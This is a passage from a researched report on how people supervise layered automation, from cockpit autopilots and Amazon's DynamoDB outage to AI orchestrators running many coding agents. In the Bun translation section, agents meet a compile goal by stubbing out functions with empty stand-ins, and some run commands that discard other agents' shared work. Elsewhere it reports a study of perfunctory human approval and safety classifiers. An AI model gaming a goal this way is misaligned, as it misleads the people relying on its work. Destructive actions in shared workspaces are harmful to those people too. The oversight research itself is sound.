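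Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they left the system on because of the cloud, ice and mountains, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency system. The company says they monitored the system and were ready to take over. The pilots had not spoken publicly about the event when The Air Current examined it.

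The pilots had the authority to intervene and, in this case, plenty of time, as one broadcast gave 19 minutes until landing. But they had no option between leaving everything to Autoland and cancelling it. One of them said on the radio that they could use only the emergency frequency, and another person on the frequency said they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. They could presumably have cancelled Autoland and gone back to the ordinary autopilot, but they would then have had to choose an airport and set up the approach themselves during an emergency.

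Autoland engaged without requiring the pilots' approval, which is management by exception, but they could only reject the whole plan. With a flight management system (FMS), a pilot can reject part of the plan and keep the rest.

Garmin kept the design simple because it expected passengers with no flying experience to be at the controls, and didn't want them to press the wrong things in a panic. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aircraft certification, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer because it leaves fewer opportunities for errors between people and machines.

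The argument is weaker when the pilots are fit to fly, because how reliable Autoland needs to be depends on what would happen without it. The Air Current reports that Garmin certified it to lower reliability standards than airliners' automatic landing systems, since an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated will probably crash anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system fails once in 1,000 emergency landings. That is far better than an almost certain crash. But if a capable crew would crash only once in 10,000 such emergencies, handing over to the system without supervision would make a crash ten times as likely.

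Careful monitoring could reduce that risk, but a pilot has to know what to monitor. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around to try again, and this limitation was not in the King Air's flight manual supplement. The supplement allowed the system's use only in emergencies caused by incapacitation, although a pilot in command may depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA was investigating and that 1,700 aircraft had the system. One safe landing shows that Autoland can work outside tests, but it is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

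### Delegating at the level the operator chooses

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) proposed a delegation interface that lets an operator give the automation a broad goal, detailed instructions, or something in between, which avoids an all-or-nothing choice. They called their prototype Playbook, after the named plays that a sports team practises in advance. The team knows what each play involves, so the captain can call it with a word and add a detail if necessary.

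The operator and the automation need a shared model of how tasks break down into smaller ones. For example, in a mission plan for an unmanned aircraft, a play called "search this area" might contain flying there, searching and flying home. An operator in a hurry would choose the play and the area and leave the rest to the planning software. An operator with more time could also set the route home or forbid the aircraft from crossing a certain road. The software would then plan within those limits and report if it could not find a workable plan.

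Unlike Autoland, this design gives the operator controls at several levels of the task. A version for the King Air crew might have let them choose another airport while the automation still flew the aircraft, planned the approach and landed. It could also have shown a passenger only the single button. Nobody has tested that combination, and Garmin would have to show that the extra choices did not cause new errors.

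Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in a game where players used a team of simulated robots to capture an opponent's flag. The players could call automated plays, direct robots from point to point, or do both. They performed better when they could do both, but reported a slightly higher workload. This is fairly direct evidence for letting operators intervene at more than one layer.

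In another experiment, the flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight. This may be because choosing the right level takes time that a person supervising eight robots doesn't have. RoboLeader's operators also found the larger team harder to supervise. Plays are also limited to what designers thought of beforehand, so an operator in an unforeseen situation still needs a quick way to give the executing layer a target directly.

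## Displays, design checks and training that address the problem

Better controls help only if the operator notices that the automation is about to do something wrong. Flight crews rely partly on the flight mode annunciator to notice this. On most airliners, it shows what the executing layer is doing, such as holding a speed with the elevator, but not why the flight management system (FMS) commanded it.

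### What the annunciator leaves out

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in the NASA report *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, trace the omission to older aircraft. They define guidance as comparing the aircraft's position with the flight plan and choosing targets and control modes for the current leg. Pilots of the DC-10 and Boeing 727 did this themselves, so there was no reason to display it in the cockpit. Manufacturers later automated guidance but based the annunciator on the older design. The MD-11's guidance software had 289 rules for choosing targets and modes, and pilots had to use several displays to work out why it had made a choice.

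One annunciation can therefore stand for several purposes. On the MD-11, PITCH and IDLE together mean that the elevator is holding the speed and the engines are at idle. More than three different behaviours produced this combination, including these two:

| | Late descent | Descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The aircraft had to stay high past the top of descent | The planned path is too steep |
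| Purpose | Return to the path as quickly as possible | Hold the speed until the path gets shallower |
| Speed target in the example | 355 knots | 340 knots |
| Usual annunciator | PITCH, IDLE | PITCH, IDLE |
| Experimental annunciator | LATE DESCENT | DESCENT OVERSPEED |

The usual annunciator looks the same in both cases, apart from the speed target. A pilot who doesn't recognise a late descent may be surprised when the aircraft accelerates, and may not realise that it is now more likely to miss an altitude restriction.

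Feary and colleagues also surveyed MD-11 pilots at Federal Express, and 203 replied. Only 59 per cent said they always or usually used the annunciator to follow the vertical guidance, while 98 per cent used the speed display. This agrees with the eye-tracking findings from the 747-400. Pilots may neglect the annunciator partly because it is hard to interpret.

### Testing an annunciator that shows the purpose

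The experimental annunciator showed one phrase for the overall behaviour instead of the two control modes. Feary and colleagues tested it with 27 MD-11 pilots in three groups. The first group used the usual annunciator without extra training. The second also used the usual annunciator, but took a laptop course on vertical guidance for about two hours the night before. The third took the same course and used the new annunciator.

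Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator without motion. The researchers stopped the flight eight times and asked what the aircraft was doing, what it would do next, and where its speed and altitude targets came from. Pilots also moved sliding strips to build the annunciation they expected to see next.

| Average score | Usual annunciator | Usual annunciator and training | New annunciator and training |
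|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% |
| Next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% |

Pilots with the new annunciator did significantly better than the untrained group at describing the current situation and identifying the next altitude target. But they had also taken the course, so comparing them with the trained group is a fairer test of the display itself. They did significantly better than that group only at predicting the next annunciation.

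That was also the least fair test. Pilots with the new annunciator had to choose one phrase and the others two modes, so the researchers counted the phrase twice to make the totals comparable. The questionnaires also used the new annunciator's names for each behaviour, so the other pilots had to translate what they saw into unfamiliar terms. Feary and colleagues acknowledge that the new annunciator made the tasks easier. The altitude question was probably less affected by this, and the group with the new annunciator did best there too.

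The groups also differed in experience. The pilots who used the new annunciator had flown the MD-11 for an average of 604 hours, compared with 1,672 in the untrained group. The annunciator might have shown a larger benefit if the groups had been equally experienced.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that showing the purpose, together with training, helps pilots understand what the automation is doing. The researchers did not measure how quickly pilots dealt with a wrong target, so we still don't know whether it helps them correct an error. The researchers also asked pilots to stay in the fully automatic vertical mode for as long as possible, even though they considered mixtures of pilot-selected and FMS modes more troublesome.

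Several pilots disliked losing the words PITCH and THRUST. Their objection was reasonable, because in the tailwind descent a pilot who sees only "descent" can't tell whether the aircraft will end up too fast or too high. Feary and colleagues thought a minor rearrangement would make room for the speed mode. Displaying both the mode and the purpose seems better than displaying either alone.

### Showing what comes next

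More than 20 years later, Randall Mumaw, who had worked on the 747-400 eye-tracking study, reviewed attempts to redesign these displays. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021), he writes that a handful of new designs had reduced or removed pilots' confusion, but that the newest airliners had changed little. He blames economics. Manufacturers want to keep a common type rating, which lets pilots fly related aircraft on one qualification, and a new interface brings certification risk and training costs.

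Mumaw's proposed interpreter display is an extra screen that gives a simple picture of what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Airlines could add it to aircraft already in service without replacing the existing controls or annunciator. Mumaw describes its design principles and some initial evaluation. The evaluation of the 1998 annunciator went further in one respect, because its designers compared pilots' scores with and without it.

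NASA has tested other displays of this kind with pilots. In *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020) compared two of them with a simulated flight deck based on the Boeing 787. One, called "Automation Does What?", covered the aircraft's path, and the other covered the automation's configuration. Another NASA simulator study, *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, evaluated a system that predicts the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the automation's current state and what it is set to do next.

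Displaying the predicted path addresses a different failure from displaying a purpose label. When the 737-300 crew left the old cruise altitude set in the FMS, an accurate prediction would have shown the aircraft flying level past the point where they expected it to descend. They could then have asked why while there was still time to fix it.

But a prediction is only as accurate as its inputs. Suppose the aircraft in the tailwind descent holds its planned rate of descent. A prediction that used the same wrong wind forecast as the FMS would put the aircraft about 1,100 feet too low after five minutes, so the descent would look fine to the pilot when it was already going wrong.

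A prediction also cannot show what the crew intends. At Cali, it would have correctly shown a turn towards Romeo. The pilots would still have had to notice that Romeo was the wrong place to go, although a predicted five-minute path into the mountains might have been harder to miss.

### Checking whether the display is sufficient

Designers can also look for confusing modes before anyone flies the aircraft. Gawron summarises a distinction between the designer's model of a system, the user's model, and the "system image", which is the device itself with its labels and instructions. Differences between these can lead to accidents.

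According to Gawron, the crew of the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 had it descending at 3,300 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the two settings looked very similar on the displays. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 880 feet per minute, so the wrong mode would make the aircraft descend almost four times as fast.

Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a formal way to look for such problems. They compare a model of the machine with a model of what the user knows, given what the display shows. In 2002, computer scientist John Rushby described how to automate a similar comparison with a model checker, a program that explores every combination of states the models can reach. He used it to find a known surprise in the MD-88's autopilot, in which a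 pilot's action cancelled the level-off at the selected altitude.

A simplified autopilot shows how the comparison works. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet. Near that altitude, the autopilot starts capturing it, gradually reducing the rate of climb to level off. The pilot can press a vertical speed button at any time to select a new rate.

| Machine state | Display | Effect of the button |
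|---|---|---|
| Climbing, with the level-off armed | ALT 10,000 | Changes the rate, and the aircraft still levels off |
| Capturing the altitude | ALT 10,000 | Changes the rate and cancels the level-off |

The pilot has learned a single rule: while the display shows ALT 10,000, the aircraft will level off there whatever the rate of climb. A model checker runs the pilot's rule and the machine side by side:

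1. The aircraft is climbing, and the pilot expects it to level off. The two models agree.
2. The aircraft gets close to 10,000 feet, and the autopilot starts capturing. The display stays the same, so the pilot's expectation does too.
3. The pilot presses the button to climb more gently. The pilot still expects a level-off, but the aircraft will now climb through 10,000 feet.

The checker reports this sequence as an error. Let d(s) be the display in machine state s, and R(s, b) the result of pressing button b in that state. The problem is that two states satisfy both of these conditions:

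d(s₁) = d(s₂)

R(s₁, b) ≠ R(s₂, b)

This part of the display looks the same before both results, so the pilot can't tell which one is coming by watching it more closely and would need some other clue.

Pilots need to know the altitude, but altitude alone doesn't show whether capture has started, because the starting point also depends on the rate of climb. If the autopilot slows the climb at a constant rate a, it must start capturing v²/2a below the target, where v is the rate of climb. Suppose a is 1.6 feet per second squared, about a twentieth of gravity. At 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second, capture starts 781 feet below the target and lasts about 31 seconds. At 1,000 feet per minute, it starts only 87 feet below. Pressing the button at 9,500 feet therefore cancels the level-off in the fast climb but is harmless in the slow one.

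Designers could show a different word during capture, or change the software so that pressing the button doesn't cancel the level-off. An airline could tell pilots not to press the button in the last 1,000 feet. Any of these would remove the mismatch from the model. However, the new word works only if the pilot sees and understands it, and the airline's rule works only if the pilot remembers it. The software change relies least on the pilot, but it could cause trouble if a pilot presses the button intending to climb higher. Designers should run the check again after each change.

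The method is good at finding rare sequences that people overlook. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, too many to check by hand. The method's weakness is that it relies on an assumed model of how the user understands the system. Sarter and Woods found that pilots of the same aircraft understood it differently, so a design may pass when checked against the model in the manual but fail when checked against what many pilots believe. Designers can check several models, but only those they think of. The result also can't show how often a pilot would press the button during those 31 seconds.

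### Training and procedures

Airlines can change how they train pilots even when manufacturers won't change the cockpit. In November 2022, the FAA issued an advisory circular on flightpath management, which it defines to include planning, guiding and controlling the aircraft's trajectory and energy. The circular treats manual flying, monitoring and the use of automated systems as parts of this job, and recommends procedures and training for each.

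The circular starts from path and energy, which is a sensible way to organise training for aircraft with several layers of automation. But it recommends practices without testing whether they reduce errors, and it can't remove a confusing mode.

Feary and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of training about guidance. The trained pilots did not do significantly better than the untrained ones on any measure of understanding, and scored slightly worse on the next situation. But with nine people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The course may have helped somewhat without the experiment showing it. It also lasted only one evening, on a laptop, which is much less than a full training programme.

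The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, cited by Feary and colleagues, criticised airlines for teaching procedures by rote. He argued that pilots would remember more if they first learned how the system was organised, and that this could shorten training. Pilots in the Federal Express survey seem to have wanted something similar. Fewer than a quarter thought their courses adequately covered the FMS's speed logic, the automatic vertical mode or how to read the annunciator.

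Procedures can help pilots catch errors even when they don't understand the automation. A pilot who always checks a new waypoint's position can spot the wrong beacon without knowing how the database sorts its entries. At Cali, though, the airline already required that check, and the crew skipped it while hurrying to land. Procedures tend to be least reliable when pilots are busiest, which is also when they are most likely to make a wrong entry.

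### Billings's guidelines for management automation

In 1991, Billings proposed four guidelines for management automation. They are his judgement, based on accidents, incident reports and experience, and he did not test them as a set.

| Guideline | What he suggested | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Make aircraft as easy to manage as they are to fly | Simpler interfaces, and instructions at a higher level than individual points | Largely unmet |
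| Make FMS interfaces tolerate errors | Software that catches more wrong entries | Partly met |
| Keep the pilot in command | Previews, active consent, and ways to negotiate parts of a clearance | Partly met |
| Keep operations within human capacity | Monitoring displays and a safe way out of manoeuvres that need automation | Depends on the operation |

The first guideline has the clearest evidence that it has not been met. The 2013 working group that Gawron quotes was still listing FMS errors, and Mumaw found little change in the interfaces eight years later. Higher-level instructions would also have a drawback that Billings does not discuss here. If a pilot could just enter an arrival time, the FMS would choose more of the targets itself, and the pilot would have a greater need to see the reasons for them.

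An FMS can easily reject an entry in the wrong format. Catching an entry that is valid but wrong, like Romeo, is much harder because the software would have to compare it with something else, such as the controller's clearance or the direction of the destination. The update that kept intermediate points on the 757's map made some mistakes easier to see, so the second guideline has been partly met.

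The Execute button, with its route preview, serves the third guideline. The preview is less useful for vertical changes if pilots can't picture the path the FMS has calculated, and pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey often complained that they couldn't. Billings also wanted pilots to be able to negotiate one part of a clearance, for instance by accepting a new route but asking for a different altitude, instead of accepting or rejecting all of it.

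The fourth guideline applies to manoeuvres that people can't fly accurately enough by hand. Billings's example was closely spaced parallel approaches. He thought automation could fly these safely only if pilots could follow what was happening and escape if something went wrong. He had the same worry about controllers, who might have to assume that a computer had given every aircraft a conflict-free path.

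### Who monitors the monitor?

Billings also wanted designers to provide independent monitoring for critical functions. For example, he suggested sending FMS entries to the ground by data link and comparing them with the clearance. This might catch a wrong entry that the FMS would accept as valid. But a monitor of the managing layer is another layer of automation that can fail too, as can a second monitor added to check the first.

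Billings cites two accidents, one involving a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and the other a Delta Boeing 727 at Dallas. In both, the crew apparently had not checked that the aircraft was properly configured for takeoff, and the automatic warning failed to alert them. Designers had intended such warnings as a backup, but after years of reliable service, pilots had come to treat them as the first line of defence. Billings advises designers to "assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, because they will."

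An example with invented numbers shows what this reliance can cost. Suppose crews make 1,000 wrong FMS entries and catch 90 per cent of them:

| Situation | Caught by the crew | Caught by the monitor | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 90% | – | 100 |
| Monitor, with equally careful crews | 90% | 95% of the rest | 5 |
| Monitor, with crews who rely on it | 40% | 95% of the rest | 30 |
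| Monitor has failed without the crews knowing | 40% | None | 600 |

Even with less careful crews, the monitor reduces the number of missed errors from 100 to 30. If q is the share of flights on which it has silently failed, and errors are equally common on all flights, it does more good than harm as long as:

30(1 − q) + 600q < 100

This holds when q is below about 12 per cent. A monitor that fails that often would be very poor, so in this example a monitor is worth having even though it can fail. Its failures should be obvious, because if crews know that the monitor is off and go back to catching 90 per cent of errors, they miss 100 instead of 600. Billings warns that the absence of a warning can mean either that everything is normal or that the warning device has failed.

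The monitor also needs its own source of information. If it shares the FMS's navigation database, it could accept the same wrong position for a beacon, and a second monitor using that database would add very little. Two simple monitors with different sources may be more useful than many sophisticated ones that share a source.

False alarms limit how many monitors a crew can use. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of wrong entries but also 1 per cent of correct ones. Among 100,000 entries, it would raise 95 justified alarms and 999 false ones, so crews would soon learn to dismiss them.

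The ground proximity warning system is evidence that a monitor can be worth having despite these problems. Because it uses a radio altimeter, it can detect danger even if the flight plan is wrong. Billings reports that after airliners began carrying the system in 1975, accidents in which crews flew airworthy aircraft into the ground declined sharply. The newer systems that regulators required after the Cali accident added a terrain database to warn pilots earlier, but that database can also contain errors.

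## Automated management of computing services and AI agents

Cloud computing companies use software to decide how their machines should share the work, and other software to carry out each decision. Programmers have also started using AI systems that give tasks to other AI systems. Both pass the three tests for management automation, but they differ from an airliner in ways that limit how far the aviation research applies.

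### The Amazon outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. To use it, a program must first look up the service's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. DynamoDB needs many addresses because each region has hundreds of load balancers, which pass incoming requests to servers.

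AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that keep these addresses up to date. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a plan that lists them, with their weights, for each of the service's names. If a plan lists two load balancers with weights of 2 and 1, the first gets about two-thirds of the requests. The DNS Enactors apply the plan by changing the directory records. Three Enactors work independently in different parts of the region, so updates continue if one fails.

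The Planner is a managing layer, since its plans set a target for the Enactors and do nothing if the Enactors are off. On the night of 19 October 2025, a timing fault between two Enactors in Northern Virginia emptied DynamoDB's main record:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then started applying it to each name in turn.
2. It repeatedly had to wait for access to the records, and fell far behind.
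3. The Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them to every name.
4. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes very old plans.
5. The first Enactor finally reached the main name and put its old plan into force there, without repeating the check from step 1.
6. The clean-up deleted that plan, and every address for the main name disappeared with it.

Running more than one Enactor kept a failure in one part of the region from stopping all updates, but it also allowed Enactors to collide with each other.

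The next plan should have repaired the record. In a talk transcribed by machine in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained why it didn't. Each update also saved a pointer to the previous plan in case an operator wanted to restore it. This time there was no previous plan, and the code could not handle a pointer to nothing. Every later update failed, so people had to restore the records.

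Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the source of the outage, and another 107 minutes to restore them all. Howard said that the responsible team received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but it got lost among the others. The records also had long random names, which software handles easily but tired engineers found hard to read. The engineers had all the authority they needed, but many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor, so the fault had disabled some of their controls.

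The trouble continued after the addresses were restored. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired during the outage. The software tried to renew them, but there were so many that the renewals timed out before they could finish, which added more work to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

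Later that morning, health checks began failing on working equipment because network settings had not yet reached some new servers. The automation responded by taking that equipment out of service, much as the autothrottle at Amsterdam responded to a false height reading. Engineers fixed this by turning off the automatic response. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it fixed the fault. The existing records continued to direct traffic, although the company could not easily add capacity. Pilots have no equivalent option, because an aircraft keeps moving when its automation is off.

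The outage shows that the distinction between managing and executing layers is useful outside vehicles. It is poor evidence that managing layers cause trouble, because the Planner worked correctly and the fault was in the layer below. Both accounts of the outage also come from Amazon. According to Kazuya's transcript, the engineers later built a formal model and found that the original design had been correct, but the running code had gradually diverged from it. A model checker applied only to the design would therefore have missed the fault.

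### How an orchestrator divides a task

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to edit files or run programs. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can act as an orchestrator.

Anthropic's documentation describes two ways to organise the agents. Claude, the company's AI model, can decide turn by turn which agent to start next and what to tell it. It can also write a script first, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow. The script's loops and conditions then determine which agents start and what they receive. To check 500 files for the same mistake, a workflow might run like this:

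1. The user describes the task, and Claude writes the script.
2. The user sees a list of the planned phases and can read the whole script before approving it, although some settings skip this step.
3. The script starts one agent per file and gives each a prompt, which is a written instruction.
4. The script collects the results and gives them to other agents to check.
5. Claude receives the final result and reports it to the user.

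The script and the agents are separate layers because each agent can carry out its prompt without a person doing the work. Claude sits above the script, much as a pilot who enters a route sits above the FMS. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of agents in a single session.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains why one agent should not plan and carry out a long task by itself. The agent may stop early, for instance after handling 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own results when checking them. It can also lose parts of the original goal when it summarises its earlier work to save space, particularly instructions about what not to do. Anthropic's staff observed these problems but did not report measurements of how often each one occurs or how much a workflow reduces it.

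### Fifty workflows under one engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used about 50 workflows over 11 days in May 2026 to translate its 535,496 lines of code. At the peak, one engineer had 64 agents running at once, in four workflows of 16 each. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

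Sumner first tried the process on three files. When he extended it to all 1,448, the agents began interfering with each other within about two minutes. One ran a command that sets aside uncommitted changes, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Each command can make sense for a programmer working alone, but these agents shared a folder. Sumner had Claude change the workflow's instructions to forbid such commands, which corrected the managing layer instead of stopping individual agents.

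The goal itself caused another problem. Sumner wanted all parts of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer could run. Agents achieved this partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The target was wrongly worded and the agents met it as written, so the error passed downwards, as it did at Cali. Sumner reports that this behaviour stopped within a few hours of a change to the reviewers' prompt.

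He could not have checked everything himself. The final change added about a million lines, which would take 280 hours to read at one line per second, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. He read samples of the code and the agents' outputs, and relied on the reviewing agents and Bun's existing tests. The tests were a fairly independent check because people had developed them for the old version. The reviewing agents were less independent because they used the same model as the agents that wrote the code.

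Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and then broke), all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. The line contained a necessary step, but Rust removed the whole line from the released version. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released, which supports Sumner's claim that the translated program was already in use.

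This is one successful project, described by an engineer whose employer sells the tool. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, but nobody ran that comparison. The project also does not show that a person can supervise 64 agents as closely as a RoboLeader operator supervised eight robots. Sumner could pause the work at any time, and a mistake in the code harmed no one before he merged it.

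### How an orchestrator differs from an FMS

| | FMS and autopilot | Orchestrator and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | A fixed set, which designers choose in advance | A new plan for each task |
| Goals | Mostly numbers, such as a speed or an altitude | Mostly written instructions |
| Repeatability | The same inputs and mode should give the same targets | The script can repeat its steps, but agents' answers may vary |
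| What the operator can inspect | Modes and some targets, but often not the reasons | Every prompt and result, in quantities too large to read |

A cockpit has many modes, but their number is finite, so an airline can teach the important ones and a model checker can explore their combinations. An orchestrator has no fixed list of modes. Anthropic names six common patterns, such as having agents compete on the same task or repeating a step until no new problems appear, but Claude can combine them freely. However, an operator who reads "repeat until there are no errors" in a script knows what will end the loop, while many pilots knew less than that about their aircraft's mode changes.

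Numerical goals can be wrong, but they are rarely ambiguous. A heading of 240 degrees means the same thing to the pilot and the autopilot, while "get the program to compile" allowed something Sumner did not intend. The script can require an agent to return data in a set format, and it rejects answers that don't fit. But an answer in the right format can still be wrong, just like an entry in the FMS.

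Anthropic has made the scripts more repeatable by preventing them from reading the clock or generating random numbers. If the user relaunches an interrupted run, the script makes the same calls in the same order and reuses the results of agents that had finished. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a different answer early on can change the prompts that follow. An operator who has seen a workflow succeed once therefore has less reason to expect the same result next time than a pilot who has seen the FMS fly an arrival. This is a difference of degree, because Amazon's timing fault also depended on a sequence that might not recur in a million tests.

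An orchestrator's operator can open any agent's prompt, recent actions and result, and can read the script that connects the agents, whereas an FMS's reasons are much harder to find. The volume of work makes inspection difficult, however. If 64 agents each finished a task every ten minutes, their operator would have 384 results an hour to look at, or about nine seconds for each. A prompt also shows only what an agent had to do, not why Claude chose that task.

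The operator can intervene at different layers too, by stopping one agent, pausing the run, or editing the script and relaunching it. If the operator stops one agent and later relaunches the run, that agent starts again, and so does every agent the script starts after it, including those that had finished. When an agent stalls and Claude Code restarts it, any files the agent had already changed stay changed.

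### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

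Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. In aviation terms, this is a move from management by consent to management by exception. This is plausible, but the agent also runs longer before stopping when the user no longer approves each action. Interrupting 5 per cent of one-minute turns is the same rate per minute as interrupting 9 per cent of 1.8-minute turns. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

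In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5 per cent were to change the requirements partway through. Claude classified the interruptions itself, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. The figures also do not show how many mistakes people did not interrupt Claude to correct.

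Supervision appears to decrease as tasks get harder. In a separate sample of actions that customers' own agents took through Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether approval becomes perfunctory. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

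An automated classifier, which blocks actions it rates as dangerous, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The overlap between the two is interesting:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they refused only six. The commands that got past the classifier also seem to have been harder for people to spot, so using both checks adds less protection than one would expect from their separate percentages.

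This study should be read with caution. Anthropic was supporting a decision to make the classifier the default in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. The 89 per cent figure also does not measure false alarms, and a high rate of them would make the classifier hard to use. Still, a refusal rate of 5 per cent is so low that a designer should not treat a long series of approvals as protection.

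Data from ordinary use is consistent with this. Users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the requests. Billings warned of similar behaviour in pilots, who he said would find ways around checks they considered pointless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people consider a request when it covers a plan, which fits Billings's advice to ask for consent at each new phase. It doesn't prove that they catch more errors in plans, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

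The classifier can also cause an indirect mode change, one the user did not command, which is a familiar problem in cockpits. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. This change is hard to miss because the approval requests start appearing again.

### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, identifies 14 types of failure in 150 records of language-model agents working in teams. It groups them into poor specification of the task or the system, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of the results. Sumner's project had examples of the first two, in the empty functions and the agents that disrupted each other's changes. The classification is useful for deciding where to look for failures, but its counts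 come from particular systems and may not apply to newer ones.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the orchestrator's effect by comparing single agents with several kinds of team while keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. On a financial analysis task that agents could divide easily, a team with a central orchestrator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

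A managing layer can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the task divides cleanly. The comparison covered how well the agents did the task, but it didn't include an operator who had to notice a mistake and work out which agent had made it.

### Which aviation findings apply to agents

The study of 1,053 testers directly supports one concern from aviation, that frequent requests for consent make approval perfunctory. The studies described here did not test most of the other concerns with AI agents. For example, it seems reasonable that an operator should know what each agent is doing and what will change its task (mode awareness), but none of these researchers paused a workflow to ask operators whether they knew. The finding that people recover more slowly after passively watching automation also applies only by analogy so far. Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to find the fault,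 but no comparison group had been managing the records by hand.

Wilson and colleagues object to the analogy itself, arguing that AI decision systems usually lack the feedback of a control loop. For example, an AI system that recommends whether to grant a loan may never receive data on what happened to the applicant.

The objection is weaker for coding agents, which can run a program, read the error and try again. Sumner's workflows used compiler errors and failed tests in this way, so it is at least reasonable to try applying findings about feedback and compensation to them. The findings fit less well when an orchestrator sends agents to write a report, because nothing comparable to a failed test shows that a conclusion is wrong. Programmers are also under less time pressure than pilots, since they can usually pause the agents and read the script, while a pilot with 40 seconds left cannot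 stop the aircraft to read the flight plan.

That makes agents a good subject for the two-by-two experiment proposed earlier for robots. Researchers could put the mistake either in the orchestrator's prompt or in an agent's response to a correct prompt, and replay the same saved results for every participant up to the mistake. Experienced users of agents would also be far easier to recruit than signallers or airline pilots.
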